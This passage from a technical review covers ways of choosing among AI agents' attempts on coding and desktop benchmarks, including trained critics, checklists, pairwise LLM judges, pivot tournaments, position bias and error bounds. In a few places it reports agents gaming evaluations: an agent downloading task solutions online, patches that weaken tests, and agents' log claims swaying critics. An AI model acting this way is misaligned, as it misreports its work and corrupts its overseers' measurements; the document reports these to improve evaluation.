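Ehrlich and colleagues also applied the selection trajectory to a pool of patches chosen by CodeMonkeys and patches from the four leading submissions to the benchmark at the time. The pool had five candidates per task and an oracle score of 80.8%. Selection scored 66.2%, compared with 60.9% for random choice, so it recovered only 27% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. The best single system scored 62.8%, so selection gained 3.4 points over it but required running all five systems.

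All these tasks come from well-known projects. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which released CodeMonkeys, warns that the search for relevant files may work less well on projects the model doesn't already know.

### SWE-World: predicting the test report

R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys both need an environment that can run the project's code, which can be slow to set up and may fail for projects with old or fragile dependencies. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replaced the environment with fine-tuned language models. One predicts the output of the commands the agent runs while working. Another, the critic, reasons through what the tests would do with the finished patch, then writes a test report and a verdict of pass or fail. The system queries the critic three times for each patch and picks the patch with the highest average.

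With eight attempts per task, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, R2E-Gym's trained critic (without its tests) reached 59.4%, and the first OpenHands critic reached 59.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted report, which makes the critic work through the tests before it gives a verdict. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%.

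However, SWE-World's critic had far more information than the other two. Its prompt contains the benchmark's hidden tests and the human-written fix, with an instruction to compare the candidate with that fix. The other critics were given neither, and they had to judge logs full of predicted command output after training on logs with real output. The 68.2% is therefore not evidence that predicting a report is a better way to select patches for a new bug. Anyone with those hidden tests and a working environment could run the tests and get the oracle score.

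Predicted reports can replace test runs when the tests and a correct fix exist but the environment doesn't. This is common when collecting training data from past bug fixes. Sun and colleagues gathered 16,550 tasks from 3,763 projects without building an environment for any of them. A new bug still needs a test written for it, and this critic was also designed to use a known fix as a reference. Even with tests and a known fix, the version used for selection misjudged about a quarter of attempts.

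Predicted output is also less useful than real output while an agent is still working. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the benchmark with real command output and 60.2% with output from the best predictor, which also had access to the human-written fix.

### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist for each task

A checklist can be written without knowing the fix. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and list what a good patch should do. The items cover where the changes should be, whether they meet the request, whether they avoid cheating (such as weakening a test), and how the code should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then judges whether a patch meets each item, and the score is:

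score = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

A patch that meets checklist items with weights 3, 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. Because of R2E-Gym's finding about persuasive logs, GPT-5 receives only the task, the checklist and the final patch.

The researchers tested this on 16 attempts per task by each of two policies:

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
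|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist also cost less than the generated tests, about $0.29 per task compared with $0.52, including scoring all 16 patches. This comparison doesn't show that checklists beat R2E-Gym's full method, because it used the tests without a trained critic. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining the checklist with generated tests worked better than using either alone.

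A checklist can catch faults that tests miss. In Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, saving a figure with a smaller inset plot could crash. One patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. It passed the benchmark's hidden tests, but the layout then ignored the inset. The checklist required the inset to keep its size and position, so the patch lost points.

But checklists can also be too strict, for example by requiring one particular way of fixing the bug. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 reviewed cases in which a patch had passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It classed 54% of the checklist items these patches failed as useful criticism and 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. Like a toxic test, an item that is too specific can lower the score of a correct patch.

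Much of the gain depends on having a strong model write the checklist. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own attempts, with GPT-5 still scoring them, the selected attempts solved only about 45% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for random choice. A developer who can use Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also have it fix the bug directly. In the OpenHands experiments, randomly chosen attempts by Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 73% of the same benchmark, far more than the 54.2% here. The checklist's advantage is that it is cheaper, at about $0.25 per task for Sonnet to write one, compared with $0.64 for a patch.

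## Prompted judges that compare attempts: LLM-as-a-Verifier

The judge in Agentic Rubrics scores each patch separately against a checklist. A judge can also read two attempts side by side and score them against each other, without a checklist, tests or training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper general-purpose models, in this way to choose among attempts by stronger models. Kwok, Li and colleagues mainly changed how they read the judge's score.

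### Why whole-number scores tie

A typical judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, for example from 1 to 5. Most finished attempts by a good agent look plausible, so many get the same high score. When such a judge compared pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, 26.7% of the comparisons ended in a tie, and a selector can do little better than guess between tied attempts.

A written score, like the YES or NO of SWE-Gym's critic, leaves out the probabilities behind it. Suppose that for one attempt the probabilities are 60% for a 5, 30% for a 4 and 10% for a 3, and for another they are 50%, 30% and 20%. The judge writes 5, the most likely score, for both. The expected value, the sum of each score multiplied by its probability, is 4.5 for the first attempt and 4.3 for the second. Two expected values are almost never exactly equal, and Kwok and colleagues found no ties.

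LLM-as-a-Verifier illustrates the difference with two attempts at a Terminal-Bench task called query-optimize, in which the agent must rewrite a slow database query to run faster and produce the same output. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faster query in both attempts. In the successful attempt, it let the original query finish, which took 5 minutes and 3 seconds, and compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it stopped the original query after 5 minutes and 2 seconds, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added to speed up searches. Indexes can change the order of rows that tie in a sort, and this query returns only the first 500 rows, so the check couldn't show that the outputs would match on the real database. The new query failed the hidden test.

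In its written reasoning, Gemini reliably noticed the flawed check but described the difference in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times with each of three methods:

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

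The whole-number judge never preferred the failed attempt, whereas the 20-level method did so 23 times. The whole-number judge would choose correctly about 56 times if a coin toss broke its 88 ties. Compared with that, using the expected value still gives 13 more correct choices on the same scale and 21 more with 20 levels. But these results come from a single pair of attempts, chosen as an illustration.

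A larger experiment gives weaker support. GPT-5.5's token probabilities aren't available, so Kwok and colleagues had it compare two attempts in writing, then passed its reasoning to Gemini and used Gemini's probabilities to compute the scores. With one evaluation per pair, this combined method ranked the correct attempt higher 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores, which tied on 10.9% of pairs. But the paper describes a pair as correct only if the correct attempt scores strictly higher, which would count every tie as an error. If so, breaking ties at random would raise GPT-5.5 to about 80.4% and erase the combined method's advantage. With 16 evaluations per pair, the same adjustment gives 81.6% for GPT-5.5 and 81.2% for the combined method.

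### Three ways to spend more on judging

The judge's prompt contains the task, one criterion and two attempts, labelled A and B. The 20 score levels are letters, so that each level is a single token with its own probability. An attempt's score, or reward, is:

R(x, τ) = (1 ÷ CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ is the attempt, v_g is the g-th of G score levels, and φ(v_g) is the number assigned to that level. The inner sum is the expected score, and the outer sums average it over K repeated evaluations and C criteria. The formula includes only one attempt, but the judge reads both, so an attempt's score can depend on the one it is compared with.

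Kwok and colleagues used 200 attempts from Terminal-Bench to measure how increasing G, K and C affects pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scores higher than the failed one.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels (G) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 evaluations (K) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 3 criteria (C) | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

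A scale with only one level couldn't rank anything, so G = 1 presumably means keeping only the most likely score. More levels reduce rounding but give the judge no new information about an attempt. Repeated evaluation averages out random variation between the judge's answers but can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets all the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Asking about them separately makes one conspicuous feature less likely to decide the whole score.

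The three gains overlap. The best configuration in the table scores only 5.2 points above the worst and still misranks more than one pair in five. By default, the system uses 20 levels and evaluates each of three criteria eight times, so each comparison takes 24 evaluations.

The resulting score also isn't a probability of success. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which adapts the method to score one answer at a time, treats the score as useful for ranking but not as calibrated. It warns that the list of probabilities a model returns may omit unlikely letters, which would slightly distort the expected value.

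### The pivot tournament

Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues compare most attempts only with a few leading ones, called pivots. They first rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, then convert each pair of rewards into a preference with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from pairwise results:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

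If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, the first attempt gets 0.57 points and the second 0.43. The rewards can differ by at most 1, so no attempt can get more than 0.73 points from one comparison, however clear the result. The tournament has four steps:

1. Arrange the N attempts in a random circle and compare each with the next one. This takes N comparisons, and every attempt appears once as A and once as B.
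2. Rank the attempts by their average points. The top k become the pivots.
3. Compare every other attempt with every pivot, which takes k(N − k) comparisons, and the pivots with one another, which takes k(k − 1)/2.
4. Return the attempt with the highest average over all its comparisons. Using the average prevents pivots from winning just because they take part in more comparisons.

The total is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 attempts and three pivots, this is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74, or slightly fewer in practice because the system doesn't repeat pairs from the first step. At 24 evaluations per comparison, one task still requires 1,776 evaluations, each with two full attempts as input. With five attempts there are only ten possible pairs, so the tournament saves few comparisons.

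With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, the single-attempt score was 52.6%. The tournament with three pivots reached 66.2%, and comparing every pair reached 67.4%. Kwok and colleagues also tested the tournament from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which pairs attempts whose current scores are close, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, and gives more weight to decisive results. It scored 65.6% with a similar number of comparisons. Having a judge compare attempts added about 13 points, while the choice between the three-pivot and V1 tournaments changed the score by about half a point.

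*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament, which needs only n − 1 matches for n attempts. One wrong decision can eliminate a correct attempt, so several judges vote on every match, each comparing a different aspect of the solutions.

Singh and colleagues argue for pairwise comparison because a judge that sees one attempt at a time has no common scale and tends to overrate solutions that are plausible but wrong. They found that comparing solutions raised scores by up to 10% over rating them separately. The difference was smaller when Kwok and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Lite. The policy solved 23.5% of tasks with a single attempt, 29.7% when a judge scored attempts separately, 31.0% with V1 and 33.0% with LLM-as-a-Verifier. Separate scoring therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of LLM-as-a-Verifier's gain over a single attempt.

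### Position bias

A pairwise judge may prefer an attempt because of its position in the prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on coding tasks, found that swapping the order of two answers changed judges' accuracy by up to 14%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of Kwok and colleagues' judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of answer pairs when the order changed, and the older Llama3-8B did so on 76.2%.

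Judges differ in which position they favour. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge that compared code on separate criteria favoured the first answer in 44.4% of verdicts and the second in 31.5%. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries instead of code, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in 794 of the 908 cases where order affected its verdict. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another worse.

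The first step of the pivot tournament balances the positions, but in the later rounds the published pseudocode lists the pivot second in every comparison with another attempt. If the prompts follow that order, a judge biased toward the second position will favour the pivots. Each pair already gets eight evaluations per criterion, so swapping the attempts in half of them would balance the positions without adding evaluations.

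Balancing doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined a related bias, in which judges favour score options at certain positions in a rubric. Varying the order of the options evened out the bias but detectably improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 cases.

The order of attempts may also matter less than which model made them. In side-by-side reviews of coding agents' runs, *AgentLens* (2026) found that order had only a secondary effect, but found clearer signs that judges favour their own model family. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same runs by agents based on those two models. They disagreed on the winner in 23% of comparisons; each chose its own family's agent in 18% and the other's in 5%. This bias could affect any pool that mixes models, including Kwok and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified pool, where a Gemini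 model judged attempts that included some by another Gemini model.

### Gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Five by GPT-5.5 | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 |
| Single-attempt score | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Selected score | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Oracle score | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Recovered share | 38% | 25% |

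Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the scores correspond to about 74, 77 and 82 solved tasks. Selection gained about three tasks, which is too few to rule out luck. In a second experiment with a different agent, selection among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 also scored higher, at 79.4% compared with an official single-attempt score of 74.7% for the same model and agent.

The 76.1% on SWE-bench Verified is an average over three models. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so selection gained only 1.4 points over the best single model, which is seven of the 500 tasks. A developer would have to run two more models and a judge for that gain.

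An earlier version of the system, which Kwok and colleagues posted in April 2026, raised the Terminal-Bench score from 81.8% to 86.4%. Its attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6 running in the ForgeCode agent. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode downloaded a task's solution from the internet in several cases, and the benchmark's team rescored those attempts to zero. If the April pool contained such attempts, both April scores may be too high. The July results avoid this problem because they use another agent, Capy.

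*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a competing method in which the judge gathers evidence instead of only reading the transcripts. It compared the two methods on five attempts per task that Kwok and colleagues had released for Terminal-Bench 2.1. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the competing method chose a correct attempt on 80 of 89 tasks, while LLM-as-a-Verifier, with scores written as text, did so on 74. Because both methods used the same model, this comparison is more informative than one with the result Kwok and colleagues had reported, which was equivalent to about 78 tasks and used token probabilities from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap between 74 and 78 doesn't isolate the value of token probabilities, since the judge models also differed.

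### Scoring steps and training a policy

The same judge can score unfinished work. Kwok and colleagues used it for lookahead, choosing each action from up to nine candidates. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench from 49.8% to 54.3%.

LLM-as-a-Verifier also proposes using the score to measure an agent's progress. In successful attempts, the rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the score rose at every step. In failed attempts it was 0.77, so the score usually rose in those too, and a rising score is little evidence that an attempt will succeed.

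The judge helps as a training reward when outcomes alone give no signal. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Kwok and colleagues added the judge's preference among the answers to the reward, with a weight of 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems in about 10% fewer training steps. In a simulated robot task, a similar reward cut the number of steps by a factor of about 1.8 and raised final success from 69% to 76%. They didn't test the reward on coding agents, for which judging long attempts during training would take much more compute.

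### Choosing among whole computer-use runs

Agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing are harder to judge than coding agents. A run may contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant to the result, and there is no patch to inspect. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) summarise each run and then compare the summaries. They call this method Behavior Judge in a February 2026 revision of the paper.

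For every action, a model receives the screenshots from before and after it and describes what changed. If the action is a click, the system marks its location on the "before" screenshot and adds an enlarged view of that area from the "after" screenshot. This helps catch cases where the agent treats a click on "Save" as successful although it missed the button. The list of changes and the run's first and last screenshots form a "behavior narrative". A judge then reads the narratives of all the runs in one prompt and picks the best run.

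The main test used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary Ubuntu desktop programs. GPT-5 solved 62.6% of them with a single run and 69.9% with selection among ten runs. Selection among five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs reached 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.4%. Selection among three runs also raised GPT-5's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on a Windows benchmark and from 68.1% to 71.6% on an Android one.

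With ten GPT-5 runs per task, 159 tasks had both successes and failures, and the judge chose a successful run on 78.4% of them. Together with the overall score, this implies an oracle score of about 79%, so the judge recovered roughly 43% of the available gain. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then checked the judge's apparent mistakes by hand and revised its accuracy up to 92.8%, because OSWorld's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions. They describe checking only the choices the scripts had marked wrong, so any bad choices the scripts had accepted would still count as correct, which makes 92.8% a generous estimate.

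Of the 12 mistakes that remained, eight came from errors in the narratives. In one of these, the model overlooked a minus sign and reported that the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to 17 when the value was −17. In the other four mistakes, part of the agent had edited a file with code, but the part that controls the screen didn't recognise the change and overwrote it. These failed runs had longer, reasonable-sounding narratives, while successful runs that made the change in a single step had little to describe. The judge preferred the longer accounts, much as an agent's claims in its log could mislead R2E-Gym's critic.

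Comparison seems to matter more here than on SWE-bench Lite. An adapted version of WebJudge, which scored each run separately, reached 50.4% when choosing among ten GPT-5 Mini runs, barely above the single-run score of 49.8%. Behavior Judge reached 60.2%. However, WebJudge used whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and broke ties at random, so coarse scoring may explain part of the difference. Other judges also vary widely in how well they choose among agent runs. On the 14 tasks in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), using the best judge to choose among ten runs raised success from 22.9% to 45.5%, while using GPT-5.2 lowered it slightly.

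A tournament of pairwise comparisons didn't help on OSWorld. With two to five runs, it scored between 62.8% and 66.0%, compared with 64.7% to 68.0% for picking from all the narratives in a single prompt. The single prompt is also much cheaper than the tournament. Ten GPT-5 runs cost about $7.20 per task, and choosing among them costs $0.03.

A strong judge can considerably improve a weak policy's results. An open Qwen3 model averaged 33.3% with one run. Selecting among ten runs raised this to 40.9% when Qwen3 wrote and judged the narratives, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklists, though, the stronger model does better by attempting the tasks itself. GPT-5 scores 62.6% with a single run.

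Best-of-n also requires every run to start from the same state and not affect the others. Virtual machines allow this for files and programs on one computer, but ten runs that each send an email or add an item to the same shopping cart would interfere with one another.

Training has since achieved similar scores without selection. In *SCALECUA* (2026), reinforcement learning on automatically generated tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld. This is close to the 69.9% that Behavior Judge reached with ten GPT-5 runs per task, and the trained model needs only one.

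## How much a weak judge can recover: eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano

In several earlier experiments, a strong model judged a weaker model's attempts, and a developer could have done better by giving the strong model the task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, as both policy and judge. Choosing among eight attempts raised nano's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 76.4%. A perfect selector (an oracle) would have scored 79.0%.

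The 67.0% baseline comes from a separate run, however. A random choice among the eight attempts given to the judge would score 68.4%. Compared with that score, selection gained 8.0 of the 10.6 available points, or about 75%, slightly less than the reported 78.3%. The selected score of 76.4% is close to the 76.8% that Kwok and colleagues report for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model.

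### Coverage and identifiability

Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish two conditions for successful selection. Coverage means that at least one attempt in the pool is correct. Identifiability means that the available evidence gives the selector a better-than-even chance of preferring a correct attempt to an incorrect one. Sampling more attempts improves coverage but doesn't make the correct ones easier to recognise.

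The proof uses an artificial case with 100 possible patches, exactly one of which is wrong. The policy produces all 100 equally often, whichever one is wrong. Suppose a selector has to compare patches 7 and 12. It should usually choose 12 if 7 is wrong, and 7 if 12 is wrong. But it sees the same evidence in both cases, so it must choose 12 with the same probability in both, and that probability can't be both above and below one half. Another thousand samples wouldn't help, because they would look the same whichever patch was wrong. The selector needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a test run or knowledge of the project.

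This example isn't a realistic model of a hard selection problem, because random choice would succeed 99% of the time. It proves only that having many correct attempts isn't enough to identify which ones are correct. Real samples often contain some information, because correct answers tend to resemble one another. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, a majority vote among eight answers raised a small model's score from 49.1% to 66.9%. The equivalent for code, choosing the patch most similar to the others, raised nano's score only from 68.4% to 70.0%.

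A reliable check on finished work may also be no help with unfinished work. For example, a program can quickly check whether a complete set of inputs makes a logic circuit output 1, but deciding whether the first few inputs can still lead to that output can be as hard as solving the whole problem.

### Critic calls and pairwise votes

The selection procedure has four steps:

1. Nano reads the issue and one patch, and answers whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. It does this five times for each patch. In the best-scoring setting, the system removes only patches that receive no "yes" votes.
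2. Nano compares the remaining patches in pairs. It first writes down what it thinks causes the failure, then checks whether each patch addresses that cause and whether it changes unrelated behaviour. It can choose either patch or declare a tie. The system shows each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same patch wins both times.
3. Nano repeats the comparisons, and the majority of votes settles each pair.
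4. The system returns the patch with the most pairwise wins.

The judge doesn't see the project's code or any test results. It also doesn't see the agent's log, so unlike R2E-Gym's critic, it can't be swayed by the agent's claims about its own work.

Most of the gain comes from the comparisons. With five votes per pair and no critic calls, the system scored 75.8%. Removing the patches with no "yes" votes added 0.6 points, or three tasks, bringing the score to 76.4%. Keeping only patches with five "yes" votes gave 76.0%, and replacing the full set of comparisons with a knockout tournament gave 74.6%. The 76.4% is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best result among the settings that Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared on the same 500 tasks.

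After selection, 118 tasks remained unsolved. On 105 of them, none of the eight patches was correct. The judge missed a correct patch on only 13.

### What the judging costs

Generating the eight attempts costs about $0.90 per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues estimated the additional cost of judging from the number of tokens each step uses:

| Judging | Cost of judging per task | Selected score |
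|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | $0 | 68.4% |
| One vote per pair | $0.07 | 75.5% |
| Three votes per pair | $0.21 | 76.2% |
| Five critic calls per patch and three votes per pair | $0.35 | 76.4% |
| Fifteen votes per pair | $0.96 | 75.9% |

A single vote per pair provides most of the gain for 7 cents. The version with critic calls costs about $1.25 in total, roughly 11 times as much as one attempt. These estimates may be too low because they seem to count only one order per pair. They include about 26 comparisons per round of votes, and eight patches form 28 pairs. Showing every pair in both orders would roughly double the cost of the comparisons.

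Judging uses a small share of the tokens here because the attempts are long. On mathematics problems, where answers are much shorter, judging used 98% of all tokens.

### A bound on selection errors

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the procedure fails when the pool contains a correct attempt. The probability of choosing an incorrect one is at most:

k² · exp(−βm − 2rσ²)

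Here k is the number of attempts, m is the number of critic calls per attempt, and r is the number of votes per pair. β is the minimum probability that a single critic call rejects an incorrect attempt. The comparator's edge, σ, is its probability of choosing a correct attempt over an incorrect one, minus one half. A comparator that is right 59% of the time has an edge of 0.09.

The bound combines two ways of stopping an incorrect attempt, the critic and the majority vote. An incorrect attempt survives all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m ≤ exp(−βm). If it survives, it wins the majority vote against a given correct attempt with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). This second limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely an average of independent votes is to fall far from its expected value. There are fewer than k² pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt,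 so multiplying by k² accounts for all of them.

If every correct attempt beats every incorrect one, the attempt with the most wins must be correct. With three correct and five incorrect attempts, each correct one has at least five wins, while an incorrect one has at most four, all against other incorrect attempts. The procedure therefore doesn't need accurate comparisons between two correct attempts or between two incorrect ones.

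With eight attempts and no critic calls, the bound falls below 5% when 64 · exp(−2rσ²) < 0.05, which requires 2rσ² to exceed about 7.15. An edge of 0.09 then requires about 440 votes per pair, and an edge of 0.04 requires about 2,240. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the number of votes.

The bound is loose. Eight attempts can form at most 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, and using 16 instead of 64 reduces the 440 votes to about 360. With an edge of 0.09 and three votes per pair, the bound using 64 is about 61, which doesn't limit a probability because it is above 1.

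*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an earlier result that is more informative about small numbers of votes. It analyses a knockout tournament in which each candidate is correct with probability p. After one round, a winner is correct with probability at least p + 2σ · p(1 − p). With an edge σ of 0.09 and one vote per match, the three rounds needed to reduce eight attempts to one raise this probability from 50% to about 63%. A weak judge can therefore be useful with only a few votes, although near-certainty would take hundreds.

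### Why more votes stop helping

The bound assumes that votes are independent and that the judge has an edge on every pair of a correct and an incorrect attempt. Repeated calls to one model break these assumptions because they tend to repeat the same systematic errors. Suppose nano misreads an issue and votes for the wrong patch 60% of the time. A majority of three votes then picks the wrong patch about 65% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 79%. The average edge can be 0.09 even if there are many such pairs, which may be why 15 votes per pair did no better than three.

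Using several different models as judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges made the same mistakes on a text classification task and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges that compared pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Neither result comes from judging code,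 but errors from repeated calls to a single model are likely to be at least as correlated as errors from different models.

### Giving the judge more information

A controlled test shows that better evidence can strengthen a judge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a pool of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and had the same model compare them, first with only the issue and patches and then with context from the repository. They calculated the edge as:

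σ = (1 − share of ties) × (accuracy when not tied − ½)

When the judge saw only the patches, it tied 32% of comparisons and got 56% of the rest right, for an edge of 0.04. Adding repository context barely changed the share of ties (33%) but raised accuracy on the rest to 63% and the edge to 0.09. The recovered share rose from 24% to 40%. Better coverage can't explain the improvement, because the attempts were the same in both cases.

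Qwen3.6-27B was almost useless as a critic of single patches, rejecting 4% of incorrect patches and 6% of correct ones. The bound assumes that critics never reject a correct attempt, but extra calls to a critic like this one would remove correct patches at least as fast as incorrect ones.

Judges had much larger edges on mathematics. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters had an edge of 0.40 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and recovered 85% of the available gain. On GSM-Plus, its edge was 0.38 and it recovered 77%. At an edge of 0.40, 23 votes per pair are enough even under the loose bound. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a mathematics solution usually contains everything needed to check it, while the effect of a patch depends on code that the judge may not see.

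### When simple rules work better

The same method recovered very different shares of the available gain for four policies. In this comparison, the system used three votes per pair and no critic calls:

| Policy | Random choice | Patch most similar to the others | Pairwise votes | Oracle selection | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
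| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The 46% for Qwen3.6-27B isn't directly comparable with the 24% and 40% in the controlled test, which appears to use a different baseline.

For Gemma, choosing the patch most similar to the others worked better than the judge, as did choosing the shortest patch (62.8%) or always submitting the first attempt (61.8%). But choosing the shortest patch scored only 29.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, far below random choice.

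A judge can also lower the score if it selects for the wrong qualities. In CommonGen, a model must write text that includes a list of required concepts. Selection with critics and pairwise votes reduced success from 80.5% to 73.0%, while critics alone scored 80.7%, so the pairwise votes caused the drop. They may have favored sentences that read better but left out a required concept. With a judge like this, generating more attempts can make the chosen output worse.

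Some tasks don't need a judge. On Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, selection by the judge raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but so did a simple program that checks whether a plan works. The judge's method used 113.7 million tokens, while generating the plans and checking them with the program used 18.1 million.

### Blind spots

If one attempt solves a task with probability q, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^k. This shrinks towards zero as k grows, unless q is zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call tasks with q = 0 blind spots. Blind spots limit the oracle score because more sampling can't solve them. Solving them requires changing the policy, for example with a different model, better tools or a new prompt. Adding a second model raises the limit only if it can solve some of the tasks that the first one can't.

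Eight failures don't prove that a task is a blind spot, because a policy with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 66% of the time.

The four policies may fail many of the same tasks, perhaps including some whose faulty tests reject correct patches. That would help explain why their oracle scores with eight attempts are all between 74.8% and 79.2%, even though their random-choice scores range from 53.8% to 68.4%.

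The ceiling also applies when the candidates are proposed changes to an agent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that however much evidence a selector has, it can't succeed more often than the pool contains a useful change.

### Choosing among agent skills

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case in "agent evolution", in which a model proposes changes to an agent's instructions, memory or tools, and the system keeps those that score higher. The pool contained useful changes, but selectors couldn't find them. Zeng, Lan and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is recognising which changes help.

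Zeng and colleagues used 100 skills as the candidates in their main selection experiment. A skill is a set of written instructions that the agent reads before starting a task. The agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used each skill at least eight times on each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selector saw only the first run, and the researchers used the remaining runs to estimate how good the skill really was.

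When the selector chose between two skills by whether their runs passed the task's tests, it picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A judge that compared the logs of the two runs was right 49.0% of the time. Regressions, the skills that made the agent worse, were 30.5% of the pool but 62.1% of the skills accepted by test results. The 62.1% figure has a margin of error of 42.9 points, so selection may have been no worse than accepting skills at random.

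A single run reveals much less about a skill than about a patch, so these results are consistent with the gains from selecting patches. Good tests can determine whether a patch is correct, but a skill only changes the probability that future runs succeed. Suppose one skill leads to success 55% of the time and another 50%. Even with perfect tests, a selector that runs each once, chooses the one that succeeds and breaks ties at random will pick the better skill only 52.5% of the time.

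More votes on the same two logs can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the runs themselves. Detecting the difference between 55% and 50% on one task would take almost 1,600 runs of each skill, at 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. By contrast, nano's judge can re-examine the same patch for a fraction of a cent.

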